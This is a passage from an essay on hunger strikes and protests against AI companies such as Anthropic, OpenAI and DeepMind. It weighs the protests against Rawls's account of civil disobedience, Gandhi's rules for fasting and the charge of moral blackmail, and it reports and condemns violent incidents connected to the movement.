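Kaufmyn said before the trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences", a willingness that matters in Rawls's account of civil disobedience. But she didn't think they were fair. She said the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans", and before going to jail she told reporters that she was not the one who belonged there.

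Her willingness to go to jail seems to have drawn more attention than her arguments did. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that responded to the group's press release by coming to her press conference on the first morning of the trial. When she went to jail two months after the verdict, the story reached Britain and Israel, and Democracy Now! interviewed her while she was in jail. By then she and her colleagues had begun to shift their focus from the companies to San Francisco's legislators. She told Gazetteer SF, "They're the ones that need to stop those companies."

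### Threats, an attack and the rule against violence

On the day Kirchner missed his court hearing, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. According to Goldman, callers had told the police that he was threatening to go to several of the offices and "murder people". The next day Stop AI announced that he had assaulted a fellow member, and that his remarks had made the group afraid he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The member was Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, and Kirchner had reportedly suggested during their dispute that Stop AI should give up nonviolence. Stop AI warned OpenAI and the police. No attack followed. Kirchner cut ties with the group and disappeared, and he was still missing in July 2026. When a reporter asked about him at the start of the trial, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and begged him to get in touch.

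On 10 April 2026 an attacker tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, was 20. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, but he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence, though one from December 2025 read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had also joined its online forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

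Both groups had rejected violence before the attack. PauseAI prohibits it, and Hall had called Stop AI a "nonviolent activist group" in KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025). After the attack, Stop AI pointed out that it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warned that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Weiss-Blatt's worry is reasonable, but it is about predictions of extinction, which protesters are not alone in making. Altman has said that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". There is no evidence that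 a fast, a march or a blockade drove Kirchner or Moreno-Gama to do what they are accused of. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks that peaceful organising steers people away from violence by giving them "something other than violence to do", though nobody has tested that either.

### Students in Washington, pink vests in Bellevue

On Monday 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the Washington building that houses one of OpenAI's lobbying offices. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that the occupation lasted two hours and that police removed 13 students. According to Khan, the students were protesting about jobs, water use and the political influence of technology companies, so their protest was only loosely related to the campaign for a pause.

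On Friday, the day Kaufmyn went to jail, demonstrators walked into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, wearing hot pink vests that identified them as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). They brought balloons and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". Bishop (2026), in *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, describes the visit as one stop in a national campaign against the expansion of AI and says it drew national attention.

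A "rogue" agent, one that has escaped its operators' control, is hard to picture if you have never thought about it. The staged scene of a group of agents turning up uninvited in their maker's lobby gives people something to picture. Nobody had to suffer for the scene to work, so OpenAI could ignore the singers without looking cruel. The lack of suffering makes this kind of protest easy to defend, but because the protesters were laughing too, it may also be easy to laugh off.

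Callender's Thanksgiving table outside Anthropic was also a staged scene, set with empty plates, but the people sitting at it had gone without dinner. A passer-by who smiled at the balloons in Bellevue might feel uncomfortable smiling at the table.

### Anthropic's first day on the stock market

More than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public. They mainly demanded that the government ban RSI or that the companies give it up voluntarily. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that some protesters were also worried about an AI bubble. The crowd included Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave a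 speech. He had also spoken outside City Hall at the start of Kaufmyn's trial, where he urged people to take direct, nonviolent action and said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads".

Police arrested around four people, who had blocked the entrance. It was a Thursday, so they were obstructing a working office, which the group at OpenAI's door the year before had not done. But four people can't block a large office for long, and the rest of the crowd was probably there to be seen. Organisers had put the rally together in only a couple of days and picked a date when reporters would be writing about Anthropic anyway.

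A different protest took place in New York on the same day, and the two are easy to confuse because each ended in about four arrests. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes protesters rushing to block the front door of the Nasdaq stock exchange in Times Square. A group called Stop Funding Billionaires feared that pension and index funds would buy Anthropic's shares, so that teachers and firefighters would bear the losses if the price collapsed. Protesters also objected to the use of Anthropic's technology for surveillance and war. One of those arrested called for a freeze on "reckless AI development", so the demands overlapped a little, but most of the complaints did not depend on the risk of AI escaping human control.

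### Was the protest too friendly?

Tadepalli found the San Francisco rally encouraging but much too friendly to Anthropic. Some of the signs were in-jokes. One read "What did METR see?", which means nothing to people who haven't heard of METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. One speaker ended a speech by shouting "shut it down!" to cheers, then hurried back to the microphone to explain that this meant recursive self-improvement (RSI). Tadepalli thought the correction spoiled a powerful moment. It was accurate, though, because the rally was demanding a ban on RSI, not the closure of Anthropic, and critics who accuse a company of wanting to do something dangerous should be precise about what that is.

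Tadepalli attributes the gentleness to many protesters having friends at Anthropic. Tadepalli quotes a person at the centre of the story, from Michel Justen's report on the rally, as saying "It's conflicting because we actually like these people." Tadepalli responds that having a friend who works at Anthropic doesn't make the company a friend. Tadepalli also feared that a half-hearted message would fail to convince the public that the matter was urgent.

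The case for speaking to Anthropic's staff begins with their ability to press for a halt. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, grants that the employees work hard on safety and that Amodei has real convictions. As Raemon understands the plan, the company will race to build the most powerful AI that it can still make safe, then use that AI to improve the world's position. Raemon doesn't rule the plan out completely, but thinks that Anthropic badly underestimates the difficulty and overestimates its own ability to stop at the right point. Start-up founders are often overconfident, and usually that is fine because the worst result is a failed company. In Raemon's view, Anthropic's employees now need a very strong reason to keep doing their ordinary jobs when they could be arguing with their leaders or asking politicians for laws that would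 stop everyone.

That is an appeal to conscience, but it gives reasons that an employee can check and reject. It also depends on employees listening. Tadepalli quotes the writer Jasmine Sun's report that some staff had begun to ask whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if its competitors didn't, and that Amodei had urged them to stop listening to outside activists. This suggests that some of them were listening. Coxon's resignation shows that a researcher can come to share the protesters' view of the company, although nothing suggests that a protest changed his mind.

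Tadepalli drew on experience to answer the objection that a harsher protest would drive such people away. As an organiser of the University of California graduate students' strike in 2022, Tadepalli met many students who were angry with the university but liked their own advisers and worried about damaging the relationship. The organisers explained that the strike was not personal, without softening their message, and the professors Tadepalli talked to understood.

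The comparison is weaker than it looks. The students wanted the university to treat them better, which a professor could support while continuing the same research. An Anthropic employee who works on RSI would have to give up that work, so it is harder to tell them that the protest isn't personal. But Tadepalli is right that a protester can be blunt without being hostile. Raemon did this without a private joke, calling Anthropic's development of AI "extremely reckless" while taking its employees' reasons seriously in the same post.

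## The view that a fast is an appeal to conscience

Reichstadter's request for an explanation from Amodei fits the most generous reading of a hunger strike, in which the striker takes the hardship on himself, makes his case in public and lets people decide for themselves. Anthropic's staff could walk past his chair, whereas a chained door would have blocked their way.

It is less obvious why going hungry should help anyone make a case. John Rawls and Gandhi offer different answers. Rawls was writing about people who break the law in a democracy and Gandhi about a religious discipline, but together they supply most of the arguments a defender of the AI strikers could make.

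### Protest as a form of public speech

Rawls sets out his account of civil disobedience in sections 55 to 59 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He designed it for a "nearly just" society, meaning a democracy that mostly works but still has some serious wrongs. A minority there can't overpower the majority and, as Rawls describes it, doesn't try to, but appeals to a sense of justice that the majority already has. Rawls compares civil disobedience to public speech because protesters act openly and give fair notice. They may warn people, but he insists that the protest "is not itself a threat". The philosopher Peter Singer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called civil disobedience "a plea for reconsideration".

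People can usually make a plea without going to jail, but Rawls thinks accepting jail helps show that the plea is sincere. He argues that it is hard to convince others that one is acting from conscience, and hard even to be sure of it oneself. Protesters who act openly, injure nobody and accept the legal consequences give a "bond" of their sincerity, much as a defendant leaves bail money with a court. Rawls writes that "we must pay a certain price to convince others" that our actions have a sufficient moral basis.

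Going hungry can be a sacrifice of this kind, but a lawful faster has no sentence to accept and so can't show respect for the legal system in the way Rawls wanted. A faster also decides how much to sacrifice. Reichstadter chose for himself how long to go without food, whereas a judge decided how long Kaufmyn would spend in jail.

Rawls thought protesters should normally meet three conditions before they break the law. They should oppose a substantial and clear injustice, such as a law that denies a minority the vote. They should have made ordinary political appeals and found the majority immovable or apathetic, although they need not have exhausted every legal means. And they should hold back if so many groups have equally good grounds for disobedience that acting at once would damage the constitution or keep the groups from being heard.

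The AI strikers have most trouble meeting the requirement of a clear injustice. Some injustices are easy to see, such as an official turning a voter away. Rawls wanted protesters to leave most economic policy to ordinary politics, because judgments about it depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs", statistics and hunches, which makes it hard to convince others of one's good faith. A forecast that machines nobody has built yet will kill everyone is at least as speculative as those judgments.

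Reichstadter's letter avoids part of this difficulty. Most people accept that nobody may risk strangers' lives without their consent, so he was appealing to a principle his audience shared. Amodei had also signed a statement that the danger exists. The remaining dispute is about how large the danger is and whether Anthropic's work increases or reduces it, and both questions still involve a great deal of speculation. Rawls therefore supports the form of Reichstadter's protest better than its cause.

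The requirement to try ordinary appeals first is less of an obstacle. Rawls imposes it on people who want to break the law, which the fasters mostly did not. The campaigners could also point to years of letters, meetings and policy papers.

His theory also suits a protest outside a private company better than it might seem. Rawls notes that public conviction may carry enough weight when the people responsible for an injustice are easy to identify and stand apart from the rest of the community. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. For Rawls the final court of appeal is the electorate, and a protester whose chalkboard names Anthropic can still appeal to the voters who walk past. Callender made that appeal explicit when he asked Californians to phone their governor.

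### Why Gandhi thought argument was not enough

Rawls assumes an audience that cares about justice and needs to hear that someone has breached it. Gandhi was more concerned with people who had already heard the argument but not taken it in. He meant satyagraha, his method of nonviolent resistance, to convert an opponent through truth and voluntary suffering.

The Metta Center's *Law of Suffering* quotes a 1931 article in which Gandhi wrote that probably nobody had drawn up more petitions or taken up more forlorn causes than he had. He had concluded that people do not secure things of fundamental importance "by reason alone". He thought suffering could convert an opponent by opening his ears, "which are otherwise shut, to the voice of reason", and that it reached the heart, while reason appealed more to the head.

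Gandhi meant suffering to open the opponent's ears to reason, not to replace it. A scholarly chapter on the method, *Satyāgraha*, lists prejudice, ill will, dogmatism and self-righteousness among the barriers he hoped to get through. These keep an opponent from listening, so a protester can't remove them by improving the argument.

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company has read the case for extinction risk and found it hard to answer. She has put it aside until after the next product launch, and will probably put it aside again then, because taking it seriously might mean leaving a job and colleagues she likes. Another essay won't change this. Then she finds a man who hasn't eaten for twelve days sitting beside the door she uses every morning. He has told her nothing new, but his presence makes it harder to keep postponing the question or to assure herself that people who talk this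 way don't mean it. That evening she rereads the argument. Whether she decides he is right or badly mistaken, she has used her judgment more than she would have without him.

If fasts worked like this, it would be odd to call them manipulation. But Gandhi presents the idea as a lesson from experience, and he was a famous man fasting among people who revered him. An engineer who has never heard of Reichstadter might only feel uncomfortable and start using another door to avoid him.

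### Gandhi's rules for a fast

Gandhi thought only some people could produce this effect by refusing food. In *Fasting And Satyagraha*, he requires that the faster has tried every other avenue of redress, and rules out selfishness, anger and impatience. He saw "no room for imitation" and told people never to fast with "attachment to success". He also thought a fast was really addressed to God and was useless without a living faith in Him. He thought it affected people who know the faster because "their sleeping conscience is awakened".

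According to a summary by the Metta Center, the faster must also be able to carry the fast through to its stated conclusion. Gandhi counted a fast as successful only if it changed people's disposition as well as their behaviour. By that standard, a fast would fail if it led a company to put up a warning label just to get rid of the protester.

Gandhi's strictest rule, in *Fasting in Satyagraha*, is that a person can fast only against a "lover", by which he means someone who already cares about the faster. The purpose must be "to reform him", never "to extort rights". His example is a son who fasts for a parent who drinks. Gandhi would not fast to reform General Dyer, whose troops had fired on an unarmed crowd at Amritsar in 1919, because Dyer regarded him as an enemy.

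The rule makes sense given how the son's fast works. His parent loves him and probably already knows that the drinking is harmful, and the fast makes both facts harder to ignore. Dyer had no affection for Gandhi and did not think his own actions were wrong, so a fast could have moved him only through embarrassment or fear of blame.

In the same passage, Gandhi objects to treating hunger as a substitute for jail. A protester may disobey a tyrant and invite punishment, he writes, but may not punish himself when the tyrant declines to. Anthropic is not a tyrant in Gandhi's sense, but Reichstadter was in a similar position, since the company did not interfere with his protest on the pavement and he punished himself by fasting.

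Affection brings a danger of its own. Gandhi conceded that people might give way out of "mistaken sympathy", acting against their own will to save someone they loved. He was prepared to accept that risk when the cause was right. When it was selfish, as when someone fasts to get money out of another person, Gandhi, in *My Fasts*, calls the fast coercive and advises the target to refuse even if the faster dies. In 1946 he went further and said that if a great man fasted for an improper cause, his own friends had a duty to let him die. (He also condemned the hunger strikes of English suffragettes and Irish republicans as coercive, according to Inquest's *A Weapon of Last Resort*.)

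This advice puts the target's judgment of the cause ahead of any response to the suffering. Gandhi needed it because people can starve themselves for foolish causes as well as good ones. Gandhi (1960), a posthumous collection, reprints a letter telling him that fasting had become "a veritable epidemic" and that he was to blame. People were fasting for pay rises and for selection as candidates for the Assembly. Rawls similarly worried about too many groups resorting to civil disobedience at once. If a hundred people are fasting for different causes, nobody can give each of them a fair hearing.

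A fast of Gandhi's kind depends on love and religious faith. Rawls excluded both because nobody can demand them, and he wanted protesters to rely on principles of justice that citizens can require one another to follow. Reichstadter could reasonably ask Amodei, as a fellow citizen, to justify a risk, but he had no claim on Amodei's affection, and a stranger who fasts can draw on less affection than a son can.

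### The strikers in their own words

The AI strikers often sound as if they accept this view. "We are in an emergency," Reichstadter wrote in a statement quoted by The San Francisco Standard. "Let us act as if this emergency is real." He told the paper that the companies were "running into a minefield" and that everyone who understood the situation had "some responsibility to wake them up to the danger", which is close to Gandhi's language about a sleeping conscience.

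The line about the emergency is aimed mainly at people who already believe there is one. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% but spends the week on routine work can be accused of inconsistency, and so can a movement that predicts the end of the world but rarely does anything drastic, as Pho observed. Sheremet made the same point in his statement, asking how anyone could expect the public to respond properly if the people who saw an emergency would not say so or act like it. A hunger striker first removes the inconsistency from his own life, which gives him some standing to point it out in others.

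During his fast, Trazzi answered an online critic who thought hunger strikes are meant to make their targets look like villains. Trazzi denied that he had presented Hassabis as one. He said he found it empowering to be completely honest about what he thought DeepMind should do, and he invited the critic to argue about it with him on the pavement outside the office.

According to an acquaintance who had tried to talk him out of fasting, Trazzi reported talking with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, a prominent researcher there, who was vaguely sympathetic. The acquaintance had expected less and thought somewhat better of the strike as a result. The critic was unimpressed, arguing that some people at DeepMind were already extremely worried about AI and that a friendly chat would not change what they did, but could imagine them using the strike as an occasion to raise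 the subject with colleagues. If they did, the strike would have worked roughly as Gandhi described, with the employees making the argument themselves.

The strikers follow Gandhi's rules less closely. Trazzi fasted in support of Reichstadter and hoped that others would follow, despite the rule against imitation. He also defended his fast by its expected results, and in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* he offers his documentary as the best answer to the critic's question of whether the fast had done more good than harm. Gandhi would probably have called that attachment to success. Callender's remark to Ferreira about bad press was a calculation about Anthropic's reputation rather than an appeal to its conscience.

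The rules about God and success mostly concern the faster's own soul, and a secular protester can ignore them without wronging anybody. The rules that protect the target matter more. They require the faster to show the target goodwill and to accept that someone who thinks the cause is bad should refuse. Trazzi's courtesy towards Hassabis therefore counts in his favour, and Callender's remark counts against him.

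### What a fast is evidence of

The theory of costly signals is a more exact version of Rawls's idea that accepting a hardship convinces others. Anybody can write online that AI will kill everyone, but very few people will go without food for 30 days to support a claim they don't believe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a passer-by thinks there is a 60% chance that the man in the chair sincerely fears AI and a 40% chance that he is after something else, such as fame. Suppose too that one in ten sincere people would fast but only one in a thousand insincere people would, so a sincere person is 100 times more likely to fast. Of 1,000 people who talk as he does, 600 would be sincere, and 60 of those would fast. Of the 400 insincere people, an average of 0.4 would fast. Sincere people therefore make up 60 of every 60.4 fasters, so after seeing the man fast, the passer-by should be about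 99% sure that he is sincere.

There is a quicker way to do the sum. One takes the odds before the evidence and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and multiplying by 100 makes them 150 to 1. The result does not depend much on the exact ratio. If a sincere person were only ten times more likely than an insincere one to undertake a short, safe fast, the passer-by would still end up about 94% sure.

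Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question. Suppose the passer-by starts with a 10% belief that it is. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, AI is then dangerous in 100 and safe in 900. A man like this one would fast in 90% of the dangerous worlds and 70% of the safe ones, which is 90 and 630 worlds. Only 90 of the 720 worlds where he fasts are dangerous, so the passer-by's belief should rise from 10% to 12.5%. The likelihood ratio is 90 to 70, or about 1.3, instead of 100.

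The figure of 70% for the safe worlds is reasonable because he fasts out of conviction, and the things that convinced him could easily exist in a world where the fear is mistaken. That world would still have worried experts, open letters and alarming remarks by chief executives. Going hungry gives him no new information about whether the experts are right, so a fast is strong evidence that the striker is convinced but weak evidence that the danger is real.

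Additional fasters add less evidence than one might expect, because they relied on many of the same warnings and several were responding to one another. At least six people have fasted against AI, but applying the ratio of 90 to 70 six times, which would raise an estimate from 10% to about 33%, would wrongly treat their fasts as independent evidence. Someone who has already taken the experts' warnings into account should barely change their estimate on learning that those warnings frightened other people.

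A fast by an insider could be better evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a researcher with access to a company's unreleased models would fast in 30% of worlds where the danger is real and in only 5% of worlds where it isn't, because what she saw at work would usually reassure her. Her fast would raise the probability of real danger from 10% to 40%. She would be much less likely to fast than Reichstadter in either case, but her decision would depend more on whether the danger is real. For the same reason, a resignation like Coxon's may be more informative about the danger than a longer fast by someone who has never worked at the company.

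Even as evidence of sincerity, a fast has limits. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that the hidden purpose of Reichstadter's fast was to prove his loyalty to other radicals in the AI safety movement. If friends' admiration makes up for the hunger, an insincere person might fast too. But fasting would be an extreme way to seek admiration, and someone who wants attention can still mean what they say. Shadrach, for example, openly wanted more subscribers, but for a channel about the risk of extinction.

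The same commenter thought the fast looked more like delusional self-harm than legitimate protest. An observer who shares that impression may be certain that the striker is sincere but trust his judgment less because of the fast. If she thinks people with poor judgment are more likely to fast, the fast could even make her take his warnings less seriously.

### Getting people to examine the arguments

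A defender of the strikers can accept all this arithmetic. When a reader asked how Shadrach's fast was supposed to work, someone replied that it would not change any company's policy by itself, but that people would wonder why anyone would suffer on purpose and so look at the arguments. On this account, the fast is meant to make a passer-by find out why he is worried, rather than just raise her belief from 10% to 12.5% and go home. What she reads might raise her belief to 50% or lower it to 1%.

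The fast may prompt her to read about the danger even though it is weak evidence of that danger. A 10% chance that everyone will die was already an excellent reason to spend an evening reading. She may not have done so because nobody around her acted as though the subject mattered, or because she took the warnings for marketing. Since the fast is strong evidence of sincerity, she can no longer dismiss the warnings as marketing, and it is harder for her to keep using other people's indifference as an excuse.

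This reply works best when people can easily find out the reasons for the protest. Trazzi was willing to discuss his reasons with anyone who stopped. Callender wanted a product warning that would have shown some of his reasons to every Anthropic user. But a person who sees only a photograph of his "really stupid idea" sign learns just that he is upset about something. Trazzi's critic similarly complained that people also pay attention to crackpots, and said that campaigners should spend their effort showing that their arguments and predictions hold up.

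The effect also depends on who sees the fast. Someone who has never thought about the risk has a lot to gain from being made to stop and think about it. Many of Anthropic's safety researchers have probably read more about it than the strikers have. If a researcher has been avoiding the question, the fast may still do what it did for the imaginary engineer. But a researcher who has thought it through and honestly concluded that a cautious company should stay at the front has nothing left to examine, and if the striker keeps fasting to change her mind, he must be relying on something other than argument.

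This problem gets worse the longer a fast lasts. Reichstadter's case for stopping the race was no stronger on the thirtieth day than on the first, but he was thinner, and anyone who passed him every morning had more reason to pity him. A person who read his arguments in the first week and rejected them had done everything he could ask of her by appealing to her conscience. If she gave way in the fourth week because she could not bear to look at him, she would be acting from the mistaken sympathy that Gandhi warned about.

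## The view that a hunger strike is moral blackmail

Critics who call hunger strikes moral blackmail think people usually give in to a strike because they cannot bear to watch someone starve, not because they have changed their minds. When Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic, he created a new harm and said it would end when Amodei agreed to see him. This gave Amodei a reason to agree that had nothing to do with whether Reichstadter was right about AI.

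Suppose a second man fasts outside Anthropic's entrance until the company promises to develop AI faster, because he believes that patients die with every month of delay. He is as sincere as Reichstadter and just as hungry. Amodei can't satisfy both men, and their hunger doesn't help him choose between them. He has to weigh the arguments about AI, which he could have done if neither man had fasted.

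If a hunger strike were a good enough reason to give in, anyone with any cause could stage one, and officials often worry that people will. Delmas quotes an Australian immigration minister who defended force-feeding an asylum seeker on hunger strike. The minister spoke of "emotional blackmail" and said giving in would bring hundreds or thousands of new hunger strikes the next day. This worry applies even when the first demand is fair, because other people learn that fasting works.

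The accusation of blackmail tends to come from people with an interest in refusing the strikers' demands. When the IRA prisoner Bobby Sands died on the 66th day of his hunger strike in 1981, a British tabloid announced "Blackmail has failed!", according to Inquest. The encyclopedia entry *Hunger Strikes* reports that Lord Linlithgow, a British viceroy of India, called Gandhi's fasting "political blackmail". But Gandhi himself made much the same accusation against other people who fasted.

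### What Gandhi held against other hunger strikers

Hundreds of campaigners for women's votes went on hunger strike in Britain between 1909 and 1914, and Irish republican prisoners borrowed the tactic from them. Connell counts about 1,000 hunger strikes between 1913 and 1922, with at least seven deaths as a direct result. Gandhi thought both movements' strikes were coercive and close to blackmail, according to Delmas, whereas he saw his own fasts as pleas to his fellow Indians. (Some of the Irish strikers might have accepted the first description, since fasting to coerce someone was an ancient tradition in Ireland.)

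Gandhi's reasoning is clearer in a case from 1926, which appears in the posthumous collection *Non-Violent Resistance* (Gandhi, 1951). A reader asked about a man whose rich debtor ignored him and refused arbitration. The man couldn't sue because he had given up the courts as part of Gandhi's campaign of non-cooperation with British rule. The reader wanted to know whether the man could sit at the debtor's door and fast until he got his money.

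Gandhi rejected such a fast as intimidation and warned that if people encouraged it, there would be "no end of scoundrels blackmailing people". He knew people who had handed over money against their will, out of what he called a false sense of pity.

Gandhi objected to a creditor fasting to collect a debt, even when the debtor owed the money, because the fast was for personal gain and he feared that dishonest people would copy honest ones. The AI strikers seek no comparable gain for themselves, but their targets could still give in out of pity, as a debtor might.

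### The fast that produced the Poona Pact

Gandhi's 1932 fast is probably the critics' best example. Britain was preparing a new constitution for India, and Indian leaders had failed to agree on how to divide seats among the country's communities. In August the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, announced his own decision. It gave special seats in the provincial legislatures to the "untouchables", the people at the bottom of the Hindu caste system, now known as Dalits. Only untouchable voters would fill these seats, an arrangement called a separate electorate, and they could also vote in the ordinary constituencies.

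Gandhi wrote to MacDonald from Yeravda prison that he would begin a fast to death on 20 September unless the government withdrew the separate electorates, which he believed would split Hindu society. MacDonald refused, but said he would accept any arrangement that the communities agreed among themselves. So nothing could change without the consent of B. R. Ambedkar, who had represented the untouchables at the constitutional talks in London. Gandhi had addressed his threat to the British government, but the pressure now fell on Ambedkar, the leader of some of the poorest people in India.

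The day before Gandhi's fast began, Ambedkar issued a statement, which he later reprinted in *What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables*. In it he hoped that Gandhi would not force him to choose "between his life and the rights of my people". He also predicted that Gandhi's followers would terrorise untouchables all over the country. Once the fast had started, he writes, all eyes turned to him as "the villain of the piece".

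He signed the Poona Pact on 24 September. It nearly doubled the number of reserved seats, from 78 to 148, but abolished the separate electorates and the second vote. Untouchable voters would choose four candidates for each reserved seat, and then all the voters in the constituency would elect one of the four. In a constituency of 1,000 voters, 100 of them untouchables (roughly the proportion Ambedkar gives), the other 900 could elect whichever candidate they found least troublesome, even if he had come fourth among the untouchable voters.

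Ambedkar thought the extra seats did not make up for the loss of the second vote. With that vote, the untouchables could have swung contests between caste Hindu candidates (those from the higher castes), so every member would have had to take notice of them. He later called the fast "the worst form of coercion against a helpless people".

Biswas disputes that account in *When Gandhi and Ambedkar came together to settle the Dalit question*, objecting to the claim that Gandhi "blackmailed" Ambedkar and seeing the Pact as the result of a negotiation. Ambedkar certainly negotiated. A press report reprinted in *The Charter of demands on Gandhi's fast* (2023) describes him leaving to consult his colleagues and returning that night to accept two-stage elections, on condition that the untouchables got many more seats than MacDonald had given them. Ambedkar's own book is inconsistent. He calls the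 second vote priceless in one place, but elsewhere he says the Pact was no different from MacDonald's decision, because he wants to show that Gandhi lost his nerve and settled for what he had sworn to resist.

But bargaining doesn't rule out coercion, since people also bargain with kidnappers. Ambedkar could have bargained hard over the number of seats and still have been at the table only because Gandhi was starving. The best evidence for this is *The Epic Fast* (Pyarelal, 1932), an admiring account by Gandhi's secretary, which reports that people forgot their differences and thought only that his life "must be saved at all cost". One Muslim leader urged the untouchables to give up separate electorates to save him. Saving Gandhi's life was a reason to sign whether or not separate electorates were a good idea.

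Even some of Gandhi's friends were uneasy about his fast. C. Rajagopalachari, a close ally, wrote in the foreword to Pyarelal's book that he had pleaded with Gandhi beforehand. Rajagopalachari had thought it wrong to threaten to die if ignorant and superstitious men did not become wise and courageous within a fortnight.

### Gandhi's defence

A few months later Gandhi replied to the missionary Stanley Jones that his fast had come from love, and that it coerced people only in the sense that his parents' love had kept him from doing wrong as a child. This explains his motive, but people can coerce those they love. A father who refuses to take his heart medicine until his daughter breaks off her engagement may be acting entirely out of love, but she still has to choose between her fiancé and her father's life.

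Gandhi also believed he was acting for the untouchables. He thought that separate electorates would set villagers against one another, and that no law could then protect a scattered minority that depended on caste Hindus for its living. He had claimed in London that the untouchables would choose him over anyone else in a referendum. He had some support among them. M. C. Rajah, another of their leaders, condemned separate electorates, and Pyarelal reports that eleven of their organisations met in Calcutta and voted for joint electorates. Ambedkar replied that Rajah had strongly supported separate electorates until recently.

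It is hard to know whether Gandhi or Ambedkar spoke for more people, and the fast did nothing to answer that question. A dispute over what is good for a group is a poor reason to take the decision away from it. Ambedkar made this point politely in his statement when he wrote that "like the Mahatma we also claim our right to err".

Gandhi's more practical answer was to let an unworthy faster die rather than yield. He argued that if people got into the habit of refusing, such fasts would lose their coercive effect. But this advice is sound only for people who can safely follow it. Ambedkar thought Gandhi's own fast was unworthy, so by this advice he should have let Gandhi die. Untouchables in villages across India would then have had to face neighbours who blamed them for the death.

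Gandhi later criticized his own fast at Rajkot, saying that tying it to conditions for the local ruler to meet had brought in a selfish desire for results. But his 1932 fast was also tied to a condition, as were Reichstadter's and Callender's. Among the AI strikers, Shadrach, who promised only to fast for eighteen days, comes closest to fasting without conditions.

### Samin's objection

Michaël Trazzi's hunger strike carried no threat of riots, but Mikhail Samin, an online critic whom Trazzi had invited to come and argue outside DeepMind, thought it would still put Demis Hassabis in something like Ambedkar's position. In his view, most protesters say that a particular decision is bad and ask for it to be reversed, while a hunger strike is designed to make the target look like a villain who would rather let a person suffer or die than give in.

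Samin thought a hunger strike was the wrong method for Trazzi's demand. Trazzi was asking Hassabis for a conditional promise that Trazzi considered reasonable given Hassabis's public statements, and he thought Google DeepMind might well agree. It is strange to approach a possible ally with a method that will disgrace him if he says no. Samin also thought the strike did little for the larger aim, since the public needs to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why.

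One person asked whether any protest avoids implying that its target has done something wrong. If the alleged wrong is causing human extinction, the target will look villainous whatever the protesters do. Another had no objection in principle to portraying people as evil, since some people are. This commenter thought AI executives could fairly be accused of pursuing profit and status, and of believing whatever made them comfortable, instead of checking whether their companies were building something that would kill everyone. The commenter thought this was less likely to be true of Hassabis and Amodei than of other executives, but didn't exempt them.

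Both replies are right about protest in general. A protester with a placard outside DeepMind accuses Hassabis of building something dangerous, and anyone who reads it can consider whether he is. But a hunger striker also accuses him of letting a man go hungry, which is true even if DeepMind's work is safe. The second commenter also suggested that people could see the executives as lacking empathy because they had not even commented on the strikes. Critics call this blackmail because the striker sets up a test of character that has nothing to do with AI, then counts the executive's silence against him. If Hassabis deserves blame, it is for what he has done at DeepMind.

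Trazzi's acquaintance, who had tried to talk him out of fasting, came to see some tactical value in the comparison, because if one chief executive responded to the strikers, the ones who stayed silent would look worse. Samin doubted that a reply from Hassabis would hurt Amodei's reputation much, and neither man seems to have replied.

A target also looks more villainous when the striker might seriously harm himself. Sheremet said at the start that he would fast for three weeks at most, so nobody could accuse Hassabis of leaving him to die. Samin's objection applies better to Reichstadter, who set no limit.

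### Does the "any cause" objection condemn every hunger strike?

People with bad causes can go on hunger strike, but they can also print leaflets, hold marches and write to newspapers, and nobody thinks that this discredits leaflets. The objection has to rest on a difference between the two methods, which is that a leaflet works only if it makes the cause look good, while a fast could work on somebody who still thinks the cause is bad. Whether it does depends on how the fast puts pressure on its target.

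People tend to pity a hunger striker whatever the cause. The Canberra Times' *Fasting becomes weapon of choice for the disaffected* describes people all over India fasting, often successfully, over everything from military powers to building plans and water pipes, and complains that one person's whim can hold up the business of government. Gandhi had hoped that fasting would be harder to abuse than other methods because the person fasting is the one who suffers. The suffering probably deters many people with trivial complaints, but evidently not all.

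Public blame depends more on what the striker demands. Delmas mentions Anders Breivik, who murdered dozens of people in Norway and later went on hunger strike in prison for a better PlayStation. Few people would have thought worse of the prison for refusing him, because few thought he was entitled to one. A company likewise risks its reputation only if onlookers find the demand at least reasonable, so a striker who relies on public opinion has to win part of the argument first. Samin accepts this and lists a just demand among the things that make a hunger strike powerful. But public opinion was a poor safeguard during Gandhi's 1932 fast, because millions of people loved him and most of them would not have to live with the consequences for the untouchables.

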